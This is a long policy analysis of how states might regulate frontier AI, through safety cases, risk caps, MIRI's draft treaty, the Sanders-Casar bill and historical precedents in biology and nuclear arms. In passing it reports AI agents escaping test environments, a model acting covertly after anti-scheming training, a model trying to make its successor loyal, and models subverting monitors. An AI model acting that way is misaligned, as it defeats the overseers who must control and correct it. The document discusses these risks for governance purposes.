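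A developer might begin by claiming that a training run will not cause serious harm outside the company. It would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice any attempt, and that staff would stop the run in time, and attach evidence to each. A reader can then see which claims the conclusion depends on. If the claim about monitors relies on the model's written reasoning, results like Astra's weaken it, and the developer has to repair that part of the argument or rely more on another. None of the other forms of rule adapts in this way without a new decision by the regulator.

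OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of capability and make the argument harder to complete than for aircraft or nuclear power. The Indian Express lists many of the practices OpenAI would include, such as tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and stopping if they do so too often, storing records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them, and having developers attack their own test environments to find weaknesses. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

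According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the senior managers reviewing each safety case would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any reviewer could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would also stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert about it in time.

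In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while smaller runs supplied "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security, and it restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases, that these and other requirements slow its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. This is good evidence that a safety standard can affect a company's schedule, but weaker evidence that the standard was high enough, because OpenAI wrote the safety argument, reviewed it and needed a favourable result. In November OpenAI also brought in four outside assessors to complement its safety cases, and one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert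 the company's safeguards, as Zvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Safety cases have failed even in industries with longer experience of using them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Unlike the Nimrod, a frontier model has neither a long record nor a design that engineers understand.

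A law could improve on company practice by giving the veto to someone who does not work for the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a developer's policy blueprint, argues that who does the assessing should be a deliberate choice. The blueprint would create a private industry of assessors from nothing. The institute thinks a government assessor could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

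### Could a law cap the risk itself?

AI Futures Project would go further by having several independent organisations each estimate the chance that a company's operations in the coming period will lead to an irreversible AI takeover. These organisations would have the same access as an employee. The state would take a weighted average of their estimates and require it to stay below a limit, such as the 1% a month for each company that the group suggests.

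The group bases that figure on invented but specific assumptions. It supposes that there are three frontier companies and that, at full speed, AI would take a year and a half to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75% chance of takeover along the way. It also supposes that good regulation could reduce that chance to around 40% without letting China overtake the United States.

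The arithmetic is correct if the risks are independent. The chance of avoiding a takeover for *n* months is then 0.99 to the power 3*n*, which falls to 60% after about 17 months, making the cumulative risk 40%. By the same method, the full-speed path corresponds to a risk of about 2.5% per company each month, so the cap would require companies to cut their monthly risk by three-fifths.

| Length of the dangerous period | Total risk with 3 companies at 1% a month | Total risk with 5 companies |
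|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30% | 45% |
| 17 months | 40% | 57% |
| 30 months | 60% | 78% |

The table also shows a weakness in the example, which assumes a period of seventeen months. The period would last about that long with no slowdown, and regulation is meant to lengthen it. The group thinks the United States acting alone could gain a year or so. If the period then lasted 30 months, companies operating exactly at the cap would create a total risk of 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each company's average would have to be below 0.6% a month. New companies would also raise the total, even if they all complied. To limit the total, a legislature would have to set a risk budget for the whole country and the whole period, then divide it among companies, as a state might divide a pollution quota.

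Probably no one can estimate such a number well enough to enforce it. Three companies operating for a year would have about a 96% chance of avoiding disaster if each one's true monthly risk were 0.1%, 70% if it were 1% and 33% if it were 3%. A year without disaster is therefore weak evidence of which assessor was right, and after a takeover it would be too late to compare their estimates. Aviation regulators can set a much stricter limit partly because parts fail often enough for engineers to measure the failure rate.

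Assessors can also disagree so much that the result depends on who is chosen. If four of them estimate 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 10%, the average is 2.9% and the company must stop. Without the most worried assessor, the average is about 0.5% and it may continue. AI Futures Project acknowledges much of this, noting that METR's existing risk report on AI companies gives no quantitative estimates, that companies would press assessors for low ones, and that nobody has clearly defined when a takeover becomes irreversible. An early marker would be a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre. A late marker, such as a billion deaths, would be easier to agree on, but governments might have lost the power to respond long before then.

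The group still considers a well-run version of this system the best regime, mainly because it would reward whatever lowers risk. For example, a company that caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to the current model would have a reason to stop using the current model at once. No rule about compute would give the company that reason. But a badly run version could displace simpler rules that are harder to game, and even a good one might do too little to encourage research that helps only years later.

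Two changes could make the estimates less arbitrary. The group suggests setting limits on several levels of harm, not just the worst. Assessors could then forecast smaller events, such as agents escaping from test environments, which have happened often enough in 2026 to test the forecasts against. Someone who predicts escapes accurately could still be wrong about takeover, but regulators could at least use the record to spot assessors who are careless or too close to the company. Regulators could also rely more on comparisons than on absolute numbers, since people may agree that a safeguard halves a risk even if they disagree on whether the risk was 4% or 0.4%.

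### What existing laws require

The main Western laws mostly regulate process. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. It does not prescribe a method for aligning them. A voluntary code of practice adds some detail. Companies that sign it decide in advance which risks they would accept, and explain for each model why it is acceptable to proceed, which comes close to a safety case. The code gives examples of safety measures, such as filtering training data, but companies choose among them. For security, the code already has a default list of measures, such as multi-factor authentication, though a company may substitute others that achieve the same aim.

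California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to write and publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, follow them, report on new models before releasing them and notify the state of critical safety incidents. If a company's framework promised to keep its models' reasoning away from graders, the state could fine the company for breaking that promise, but the company could also drop the promise by publishing a revised framework and its reasons for the change. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

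These laws give legal force to practices that leading companies had already adopted. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the companies' policies provide for evaluations before and after release and set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate. Complying need not be burdensome. In May OpenAI (2026) published a single document explaining how its practices fit both the Californian law and the European code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's processes cover models it has released, but that they cover models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. A law that allowed such limited coverage of internal models would miss much of the danger that worries Amodei and AI Futures Project, which arises while a company is still training a model or using it for research.

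China has gone furthest in specifying techniques and results. Under its 2024 standard for generative AI services, TC260-003, providers must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful, and must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. A model's answers must be acceptable in at least 90% of a sample of test questions. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of those it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those on a list of harmless ones. The limit on refusing harmless questions is sensible, because it stops a model from passing by refusing everything. But the standard mainly covers what a chatbot says, including political content that the state forbids. It shows that a government can write precise technical rules for AI where officials know what they want and can check it by asking a model questions. Officials cannot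 yet do either when the aim is to keep control of a highly capable model.

Process laws need a further penalty for a company that completes every step and still releases a dangerous model. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm, without a general exemption for companies that followed the procedure, would give the other duties consequences. It also calls liability the hardest part to define. Liability cannot compensate anyone for an AI takeover, but incidents like the Hugging Face break-in have identifiable victims, and a company that expected to pay damages would have a reason to look for better methods than those in its published plan.

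## Can a state forbid some lines of AI research and permit others?

A research restriction, unlike a method mandate, puts some subjects off limits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI contains the most detailed proposal for one. One of its articles lists the research that member countries would have to restrict, and the next covers enforcement.

### What MIRI's draft would restrict

The draft restricts research only if it would bring superintelligence materially closer or make it harder to check that countries are obeying the treaty.

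| Research the draft restricts | Why |
|---|---|
| Training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically cut the compute it needs | A training run within the legal limit could produce a dangerous model |
| Methods for training a model across scattered computers, outside monitored facilities | Inspectors could no longer find large training runs by watching large data centres |
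| Advances in manufacturing AI chips | Monitoring is feasible because very few firms can make the chips |
| Faster or more efficient AI chips | A secret data centre would use less electricity and be harder to notice |

Research on specific applications stays legal, and the draft encourages it. Examples include drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

An international technical body would sort restricted work into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and open it to review by the body's research division. They would have to prevent "prohibited" research and could not fund, teach or publish it. The draft does not say which of the four kinds belongs in which class, so a chip designer who read it would know that her work was restricted, but not whether she had to report it or stop.

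Every member country would have a representative in the research division, which would answer researchers' questions and could redraw the categories. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could move a boundary immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approved it, and the United States and China, as the council's first members, would each have a veto. Scher and colleagues favor requiring consensus because it makes the rules hard to weaken. But it also makes it hard to permanently ban a newly discovered method, and one government could let the emergency ban expire after the method had become widely known.

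For training runs, the draft reverses the default. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that many 2025 models exceeded, and leave runs below 10²² unmonitored. In between, a developer would need approval and could use only techniques on an official list. A new technique would be illegal at that scale until someone added it to the list, even if nobody had found it dangerous. The list would also help inspectors, because an unfamiliar technique in a training run would be evidence of restricted research.

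Researchers will sometimes make a forbidden discovery by accident. Each country would need a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries, and would share the reports with the international research division. Scher and colleagues suggest the US Department of Energy's procedures for sensitive information as a model. But their article on enforcement includes no leniency for someone who promptly reports an accident. A country that adopted the article should probably add it, since a researcher who fears prison has a good reason to keep quiet. Containment would be difficult in any case, because an algorithmic discovery may be a single idea that a whole team already remembers.

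Scher and colleagues do not specify exactly when the restrictions would end. They suggest waiting for an alignment field with a record of solving problems over many years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build it. Governments might also want solutions to mass unemployment and the concentration of power first.

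Given these conditions, the restrictions would slow the research that could end them unless the technical body quickly added safety techniques to its list. Many new alignment methods are training methods, and some would also make models more capable. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, even above the compute limit, and the head of the technical body could extend them to other work that seemed safe, but a government could veto an exemption.

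### Could the research rules stand alone?

In MIRI's plan, the research rules are meant to keep a halt from gradually failing as algorithms improve. The treaty would cap training compute and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At their full rated speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms kept improving about threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the same chips could get an equivalent result in eight months with the algorithms available a year later, and in less than three months with those available after two years. Eventually home computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

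Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips from the start.

If a state adopted the ban on better training methods without limiting compute, companies would run known methods on more chips. If the compute in the largest runs grew fourfold a year and algorithms would otherwise have improved threefold, the ban would reduce the combined growth from twelvefold to fourfold. Measured in doublings, that is a little over half the previous pace. So the research rules could work as a milder restraint, similar in effect to a pace limit.

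But research restrictions alone, though milder than the full treaty, would be harder to enforce. Inspectors can compare a training run with a list of approved techniques only if they know about the run. Without compulsory reporting of large runs, a government would learn about forbidden methods mainly from published papers, interviews and informers.

A smaller restriction, forbidding only the methods that would make later monitoring impossible, makes more sense by itself. It would mainly cover methods for training across scattered computers. If the law exempted registered data centres, leading companies would lose little, and the government could still impose a compute limit later. A state that wanted to go further could start by restricting funding and publication. Scher and colleagues expect this to have a large effect, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

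The wording would determine how mild any such law was. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has another version of the research rules, *Article VIII*. It restricts methods that would improve frontier models' capabilities or the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI. It also covers all research into forms of AI beyond machine learning, and has no exemption for applications. A company that found a cheaper way to answer customers' questions with AI could therefore be doing restricted research. Scher and colleagues leave room for such work by using words like "significantly" and "dramatically", but somebody has to decide what those words mean.

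### What might a state permit or favour?

A legislature could instead list the research it considers safe. It could then require a licence for everything else, or just give the listed work public money and faster approval. A licence requirement deals better with unforeseen research because it makes dangerous new approaches illegal by default, but it also blocks harmless ones until they are licensed. Lists also go out of date, as did Bostrom's list of technologies to promote, which included superintelligence.

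Research on single-task systems is the easiest to defend. A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins cannot plan a takeover, because it has learned nothing about people or computers. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows how useful such a model can be. Its developers published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of them shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But people could still misuse a narrow system, for example by designing toxins with a protein-design tool. Many valuable jobs also require a fairly general system. An assistant for a hospital doctor has to understand language, medicine, some law and a good deal about patients.

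Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and prominent advocate of AI safety, would keep AI's broad knowledge but remove its goals. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts, one to generate theories that explain the available data and another to answer questions using those theories. Its answers would be probabilities, which would reflect uncertainty when several theories fitted the data. They argue that a system with no goals of its own has no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off. The system could also screen the actions of ordinary AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, so that other software could block the action if the chance was too high.

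The evidence for this is mostly theoretical. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and does not report a system that could compete with a frontier model. The main doubt is whether a system without goals would stay that way in use. Someone could ask it which action would most likely achieve some aim, carry out the action, and ask again. A short program could automate this, and the program and the system together would be an agent. Developers have already turned language models, which begin as predictors of text, into agents in much this way. A law that favoured Scientist AI would therefore also have to restrict how people used it, and companies would have to give up the autonomous work that many customers now pay for.

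Formal proof offers the strongest assurance of safety where it is possible. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Bengio and others described "guaranteed safe AI", which requires a mathematical description of the world in which the AI acts, a precise statement of what must not happen, and a computer-checkable proof that the AI will stay within those bounds. Unlike tests, the proof covers every situation in the description, including those nobody thought to try.

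Engineers have produced such proofs for small systems. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved some safety properties of experimental neural networks for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, whereas Scher and colleagues put the number of weights in modern models at hundreds of billions to trillions.

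Better tools may reduce the gap in size. A harder problem is that a proof about a chatbot would need a mathematical description of how people react to advice and what counts as harming them, and nobody has one. If the description is wrong, even a valid proof gives false confidence. For now, this approach suits a power-grid controller much better than a general assistant. A law that permitted only AI with proven bounds would therefore in effect halt frontier development.

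### Three hard cases

Suppose a safety team wants to know why a model flatters its users. The team removes the training examples responsible and unexpectedly finds that the model now reaches the same ability with 40% less compute. The broader wording on the book's website would restrict this result because it improves efficiency. The wording of Scher and colleagues probably would not, since a 40% reduction is hardly dramatic. But ten discoveries of that size would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 165 if their effects multiplied, so the regulator would have to keep a running total of small improvements. The regulator could try to let the team publish the safety result while withholding the efficient recipe, but in this case both consist of the same list of training examples.

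A method for training across scattered data centres is easier to classify, because its effect on monitoring is obvious from the start. It also has harmless uses, such as letting hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records, or letting universities combine small groups of chips. A law could allow for these by exempting small models and registered facilities. A ban might slow further improvements, but much of the knowledge is already public. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method that matched ordinary training in their tests although the groups of chips communicated 500 times less.

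The hardest case is a narrow model that turns out to be general. A company might get an exemption to train a model on proteins and genes, add scientific papers so that biologists can question it in English, and end up with a model that can also write software and plan experiments. This could happen even if the company described its project honestly. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. But compute is a poor way to tell narrow models from general ones. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so a similar model would need an exemption under the draft, while many small chatbots would fall below the limit.

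The draft deals with this partly by letting the technical body test models during and after training, and pause a run if it sees worrying capabilities. It would make sense for exemptions to depend on those results rather than on the company having written "biology" in its application.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

A rule based on what a system can do need not restrict research at all. The permanent ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act applies to superintelligence, however it is built. The definition narrowed during September 2026. Sanders and Casar's early summary included AI that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the definition announced with the bill on 23 September covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.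 A system roughly equal to people might therefore escape the permanent ban.

It might still fall under another part of the bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, also lists the ability to develop new AI in place of humans.

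After the temporary pause, developers would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work on advanced systems, and need its approval before releasing them publicly. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, changed or disabled. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

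The permanent ban prohibits superintelligence itself, while MIRI's research rules prohibit work that might lead to it. The ban leaves more research legal and would cover a superintelligence built by a method that no legislator had foreseen. Regulators also wouldn't have to judge a project before anyone knows its results. But they may be able to confirm that a system is superintelligent only after a developer has built it. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes that people could still destroy it. Scher and colleagues restrict earlier steps because nobody knows where the point of no return is, and someone could pass it by accident.

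The precursor ban is meant to act earlier, but it may cover far more than its sponsors intend. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but if any capacity to deceive people is enough to trigger the ban, it would cover models already in use. One model still took occasional covert actions after OpenAI had trained it against scheming. The department could set a minimum level, such as a rate of deception in a standard test, but that would make the ban much more like a method mandate, with the problems of choosing a good test.

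Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. President Trump said the same week that he would encourage superintelligence, not restrict it. Casar promoted the bill again when Amodei published his outline in November, according to Common Dreams, but it has not left committee. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

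### Freedom of research and speech

A ban on research, unlike a limit on training runs, affects what people may write and teach as well as what they do with machines. In the United States it would certainly face a constitutional challenge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Some restrictions on code may still be legal, but a government would have to justify them.

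The restrictions would also affect people who had done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They suggest interviewing researchers who have worked on restricted subjects or work in neighbouring fields, and monitoring their employment. They also raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. If penalties were that severe and an official could change the categories overnight, many people would avoid legal work close to the boundary, including some safety research.

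Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that allowing it would eventually be worse for freedom, because governments determined to prevent superintelligence would have to monitor ordinary people's computers as algorithms improved. This is a good argument if the halt has to last for decades. It is a much weaker argument for a mild restriction of two or three years, since home computers are unlikely to become dangerous enough to need monitoring so soon.

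A state could also reduce the harm by writing the law carefully. It could restrict large experiments and the code needed to repeat them, but leave theory, criticism and journalism alone. Researchers could get a binding answer on whether a project is allowed before they start it, and the law could protect them from punishment for work that was legal when they did it. The state could also use MIRI's class of controlled research, which lets people continue their work while officials monitor it. It could pay researchers who had to give up their subject, as an international programme did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

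### Lost benefits

Scher and colleagues exempt research on applications from their treaty so that fewer benefits would be lost, and they hope the damage outside AI would be negligible. Casar told reporters he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. These replies are convincing for something like a better protein model, but weaker for discoveries that depend on general reasoning across several fields, which may need the kind of system the restrictions would prevent.

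The hope that a ban would do negligible damage is also more plausible for research on training algorithms than for research on chips. More efficient AI chips would reduce the electricity that data centres need for any AI model, including the narrow ones the treaty encourages. Some manufacturing processes for AI chips also produce smartphone chips, so a ban on improving those processes could hold back products unrelated to superintelligence. MIRI has a reason to accept this harm, because over several decades better chips would make data centres much easier to hide. A state that wanted only a few years of restraint could probably leave chip research out of its law and lose little protection.

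## What happened when governments restricted or redirected research before?

Each of the five kinds of restraint has a rough precedent in biology or nuclear arms. American rules on recombinant DNA were a method mandate, and those on gain-of-function research are a research restriction. The Partial Test Ban Treaty was partly an attempt at a pace limit, the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed something like an allocation rule, and the Biological Weapons Convention is a full halt with an exception for defence. American controls on cryptography are a further case, in which the government tried to contain an idea.

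### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and putting DNA from animal viruses into them. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says everyone observed it. But nobody inspected laboratories, so that claim can only hold for work other scientists would have heard about. The Soviet Union was then setting up a secret weapons programme that would use the same techniques.

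About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments with containment matched to each experiment's risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their recommendations into guidelines in 1976. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and more of one kind of containment could make up for less of the other. Cloning primate DNA, for example, required either a P4 laboratory or a P3 laboratory with an even weaker strain. The guidelines still banned a few experiments, such as deliberately releasing modified organisms.

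NIH made the guidelines a condition of its grants and left most of the checking to committees at each institution, which is still roughly how the system works. According to NIH (2026), institutions must register a biosafety committee, update its details every year and report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, or immediately if somebody has been exposed to certain hazards. The system has always depended on people reporting themselves and their colleagues. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and started again, but the public learned of it only months later, from a journalist.

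The guidelines have nevertheless lasted. NIH began loosening them in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines, after nearly 50 years, with a policy that covers all biohazards and has lighter requirements for low-risk work. In *Self-Regulation of Science* (2016), Baskin, Gatter and colleagues use the history of the first guidelines to argue that scientists can regulate themselves.

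The closest equivalent in AI is a rule that matches a model's safeguards to its capabilities. Anthropic introduced one for its own models in 2023, based on biosafety levels. But Berg's colleagues were mostly academics, few of them had money at stake, and much of the American work depended on one funder. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique during the moratorium, but the first company built on it, Genentech, was not founded until 1976. Biologists also found that the organisms were less dangerous than they had feared, so complying became easier with each revision. A similar rule for AI would have to hold up while each new model needed stricter and more expensive safeguards than the one before.

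### Gain-of-function research on pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily or infecting new hosts, often to learn which natural strains are dangerous. In 2011 two teams reported making H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals. The funding pause initially stopped 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue. In December 2017 the government replaced it with case-by-case review by a panel, which examined only a handful of projects in the following years.

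NIH relied heavily on what grant holders told it. In 2016 its staff asked EcoHealth Alliance, a research nonprofit, whether experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they did not, and NIH agreed, but required the group to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as fast as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic, but the episode shows that an agency may know little about an experiment even after asking about it.

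The federal rules did not cover research without federal funding. In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the virus that causes COVID-19. University officials said the rules did not apply to the study because it was not federally funded, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes a US policy that would have required special review of more pathogen experiments, though fewer than an earlier proposal. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to end federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and replace the policy within 120 days. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research*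 (2025) claims that researchers had used subjective readings of earlier rules to evade oversight. NIH's instructions, quoted by the University of Maine, were to terminate such projects in countries of concern or countries with poor oversight, and to suspend the others. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

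The United States Government (2026) took 441 days to issue the replacement policy, which came out on 20 July. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if significant harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making an organism more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct pathogen. If a project might produce one of these outcomes, an independent body has to review it before an agency can fund it.

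Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, their institutions must certify the answers, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. A researcher who answers falsely can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Anyone who produces a forbidden result by accident must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The policy also allows penalties for failing to recognise such a result, which encourages researchers to be careful but may also discourage them from examining their results closely.

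Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says officials could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories will impede work against outbreaks. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined criteria for what counts as dangerous.

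NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. The policy's main deadline for agencies to issue guidance was 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still told researchers to watch for the guidance. Officials had described the suspension as temporary, but it had lasted well over a year, mostly because nobody had finished writing the rules that would end it. By comparison, the biologists at Asilomar took seven months to agree on a replacement for their own suspension.

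This is the closest precedent for banning named lines of AI research, and it has the same problem of classifying an experiment before anyone knows the result. Withholding federal research grants, the government's main means of control, is much weaker in AI because frontier companies do not depend on them. Sandberg gives another example of how withholding federal money can fail to stop research. A 1996 law ended federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private donors and some states paid for stem-cell work instead.

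The policy on pathogens leaves some AI research unrestricted. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that scientists may still use purely computational methods to design new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. A rule on making agents is easier to enforce than one on designing them, because a laboratory needs materials and equipment, but it leaves the designs available to anyone who ignores the rules.

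### The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. They could not agree on how to check for underground explosions, which could look like earthquakes on the instruments of the time. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets offered three. The three governments then agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and to leave underground tests legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

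The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty does not provide for inspectors, but each country could check the others without asking permission. Aircraft could collect radioactive particles from an atmospheric test thousands of kilometres away, as an American plane had done after the first Soviet test in 1949, and in October 1963 the United States launched its first satellites for detecting nuclear explosions in space.

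None of the three original parties is known to have deliberately tested in a banned environment since, though some underground tests leaked radioactive material. The most famous suspected breach is a flash that an American satellite detected over the South Atlantic in 1979. Experts still disagree about whether it was a nuclear test and, if so, who conducted it. Even a good detection system can therefore leave doubt about who broke a rule. France and China stayed out of the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty held among its main parties anyway, and people's exposure to fallout dropped sharply after 1963.

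The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed nuclear tests only underground, largely failed to slow the arms race. After signing it, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 1,200 tests, roughly twice as many as before. Underground testing cost more and ruled out the largest explosions, but designers could still develop new warheads.

A later treaty is a closer match for a ceiling on training compute, and its history shows that countries can spend years arguing over how to measure a simple numerical limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit, partly because the rock under the main Soviet site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, which made explosions there look larger. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two sides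 had agreed on measurements at the test sites.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left underground nuclear testing legal, alongside its own limits on AI training. The 1963 ban suggests that rivals can enforce a limit on something large and visible, but also that developers will shift to whatever remains legal. For AI, that would probably mean better algorithms, which might matter more than underground testing did.

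### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In early 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and its government wanted a plan to stop other countries from building them. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked five consultants to draft it. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, headed the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas.

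The consultants rejected the obvious plan, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check on them. The same mines and plants could serve peaceful or military purposes, and a country's intentions might change overnight. Inspectors would have to understand the plants as well as the engineers running them, and the consultants doubted that such talented people would want to spend their careers policing. Constantly inspecting one another's industries would also make countries more suspicious.

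The group instead divided the work by danger. It classed mining uranium, producing material suitable for bombs and making weapons as dangerous. An international authority would own or run the mines and plants, and would do its own research to stay ahead of anyone who cheated. Countries and companies could carry out safe activities under licence, including medical uses of radioactive materials, small research reactors and some power plants.

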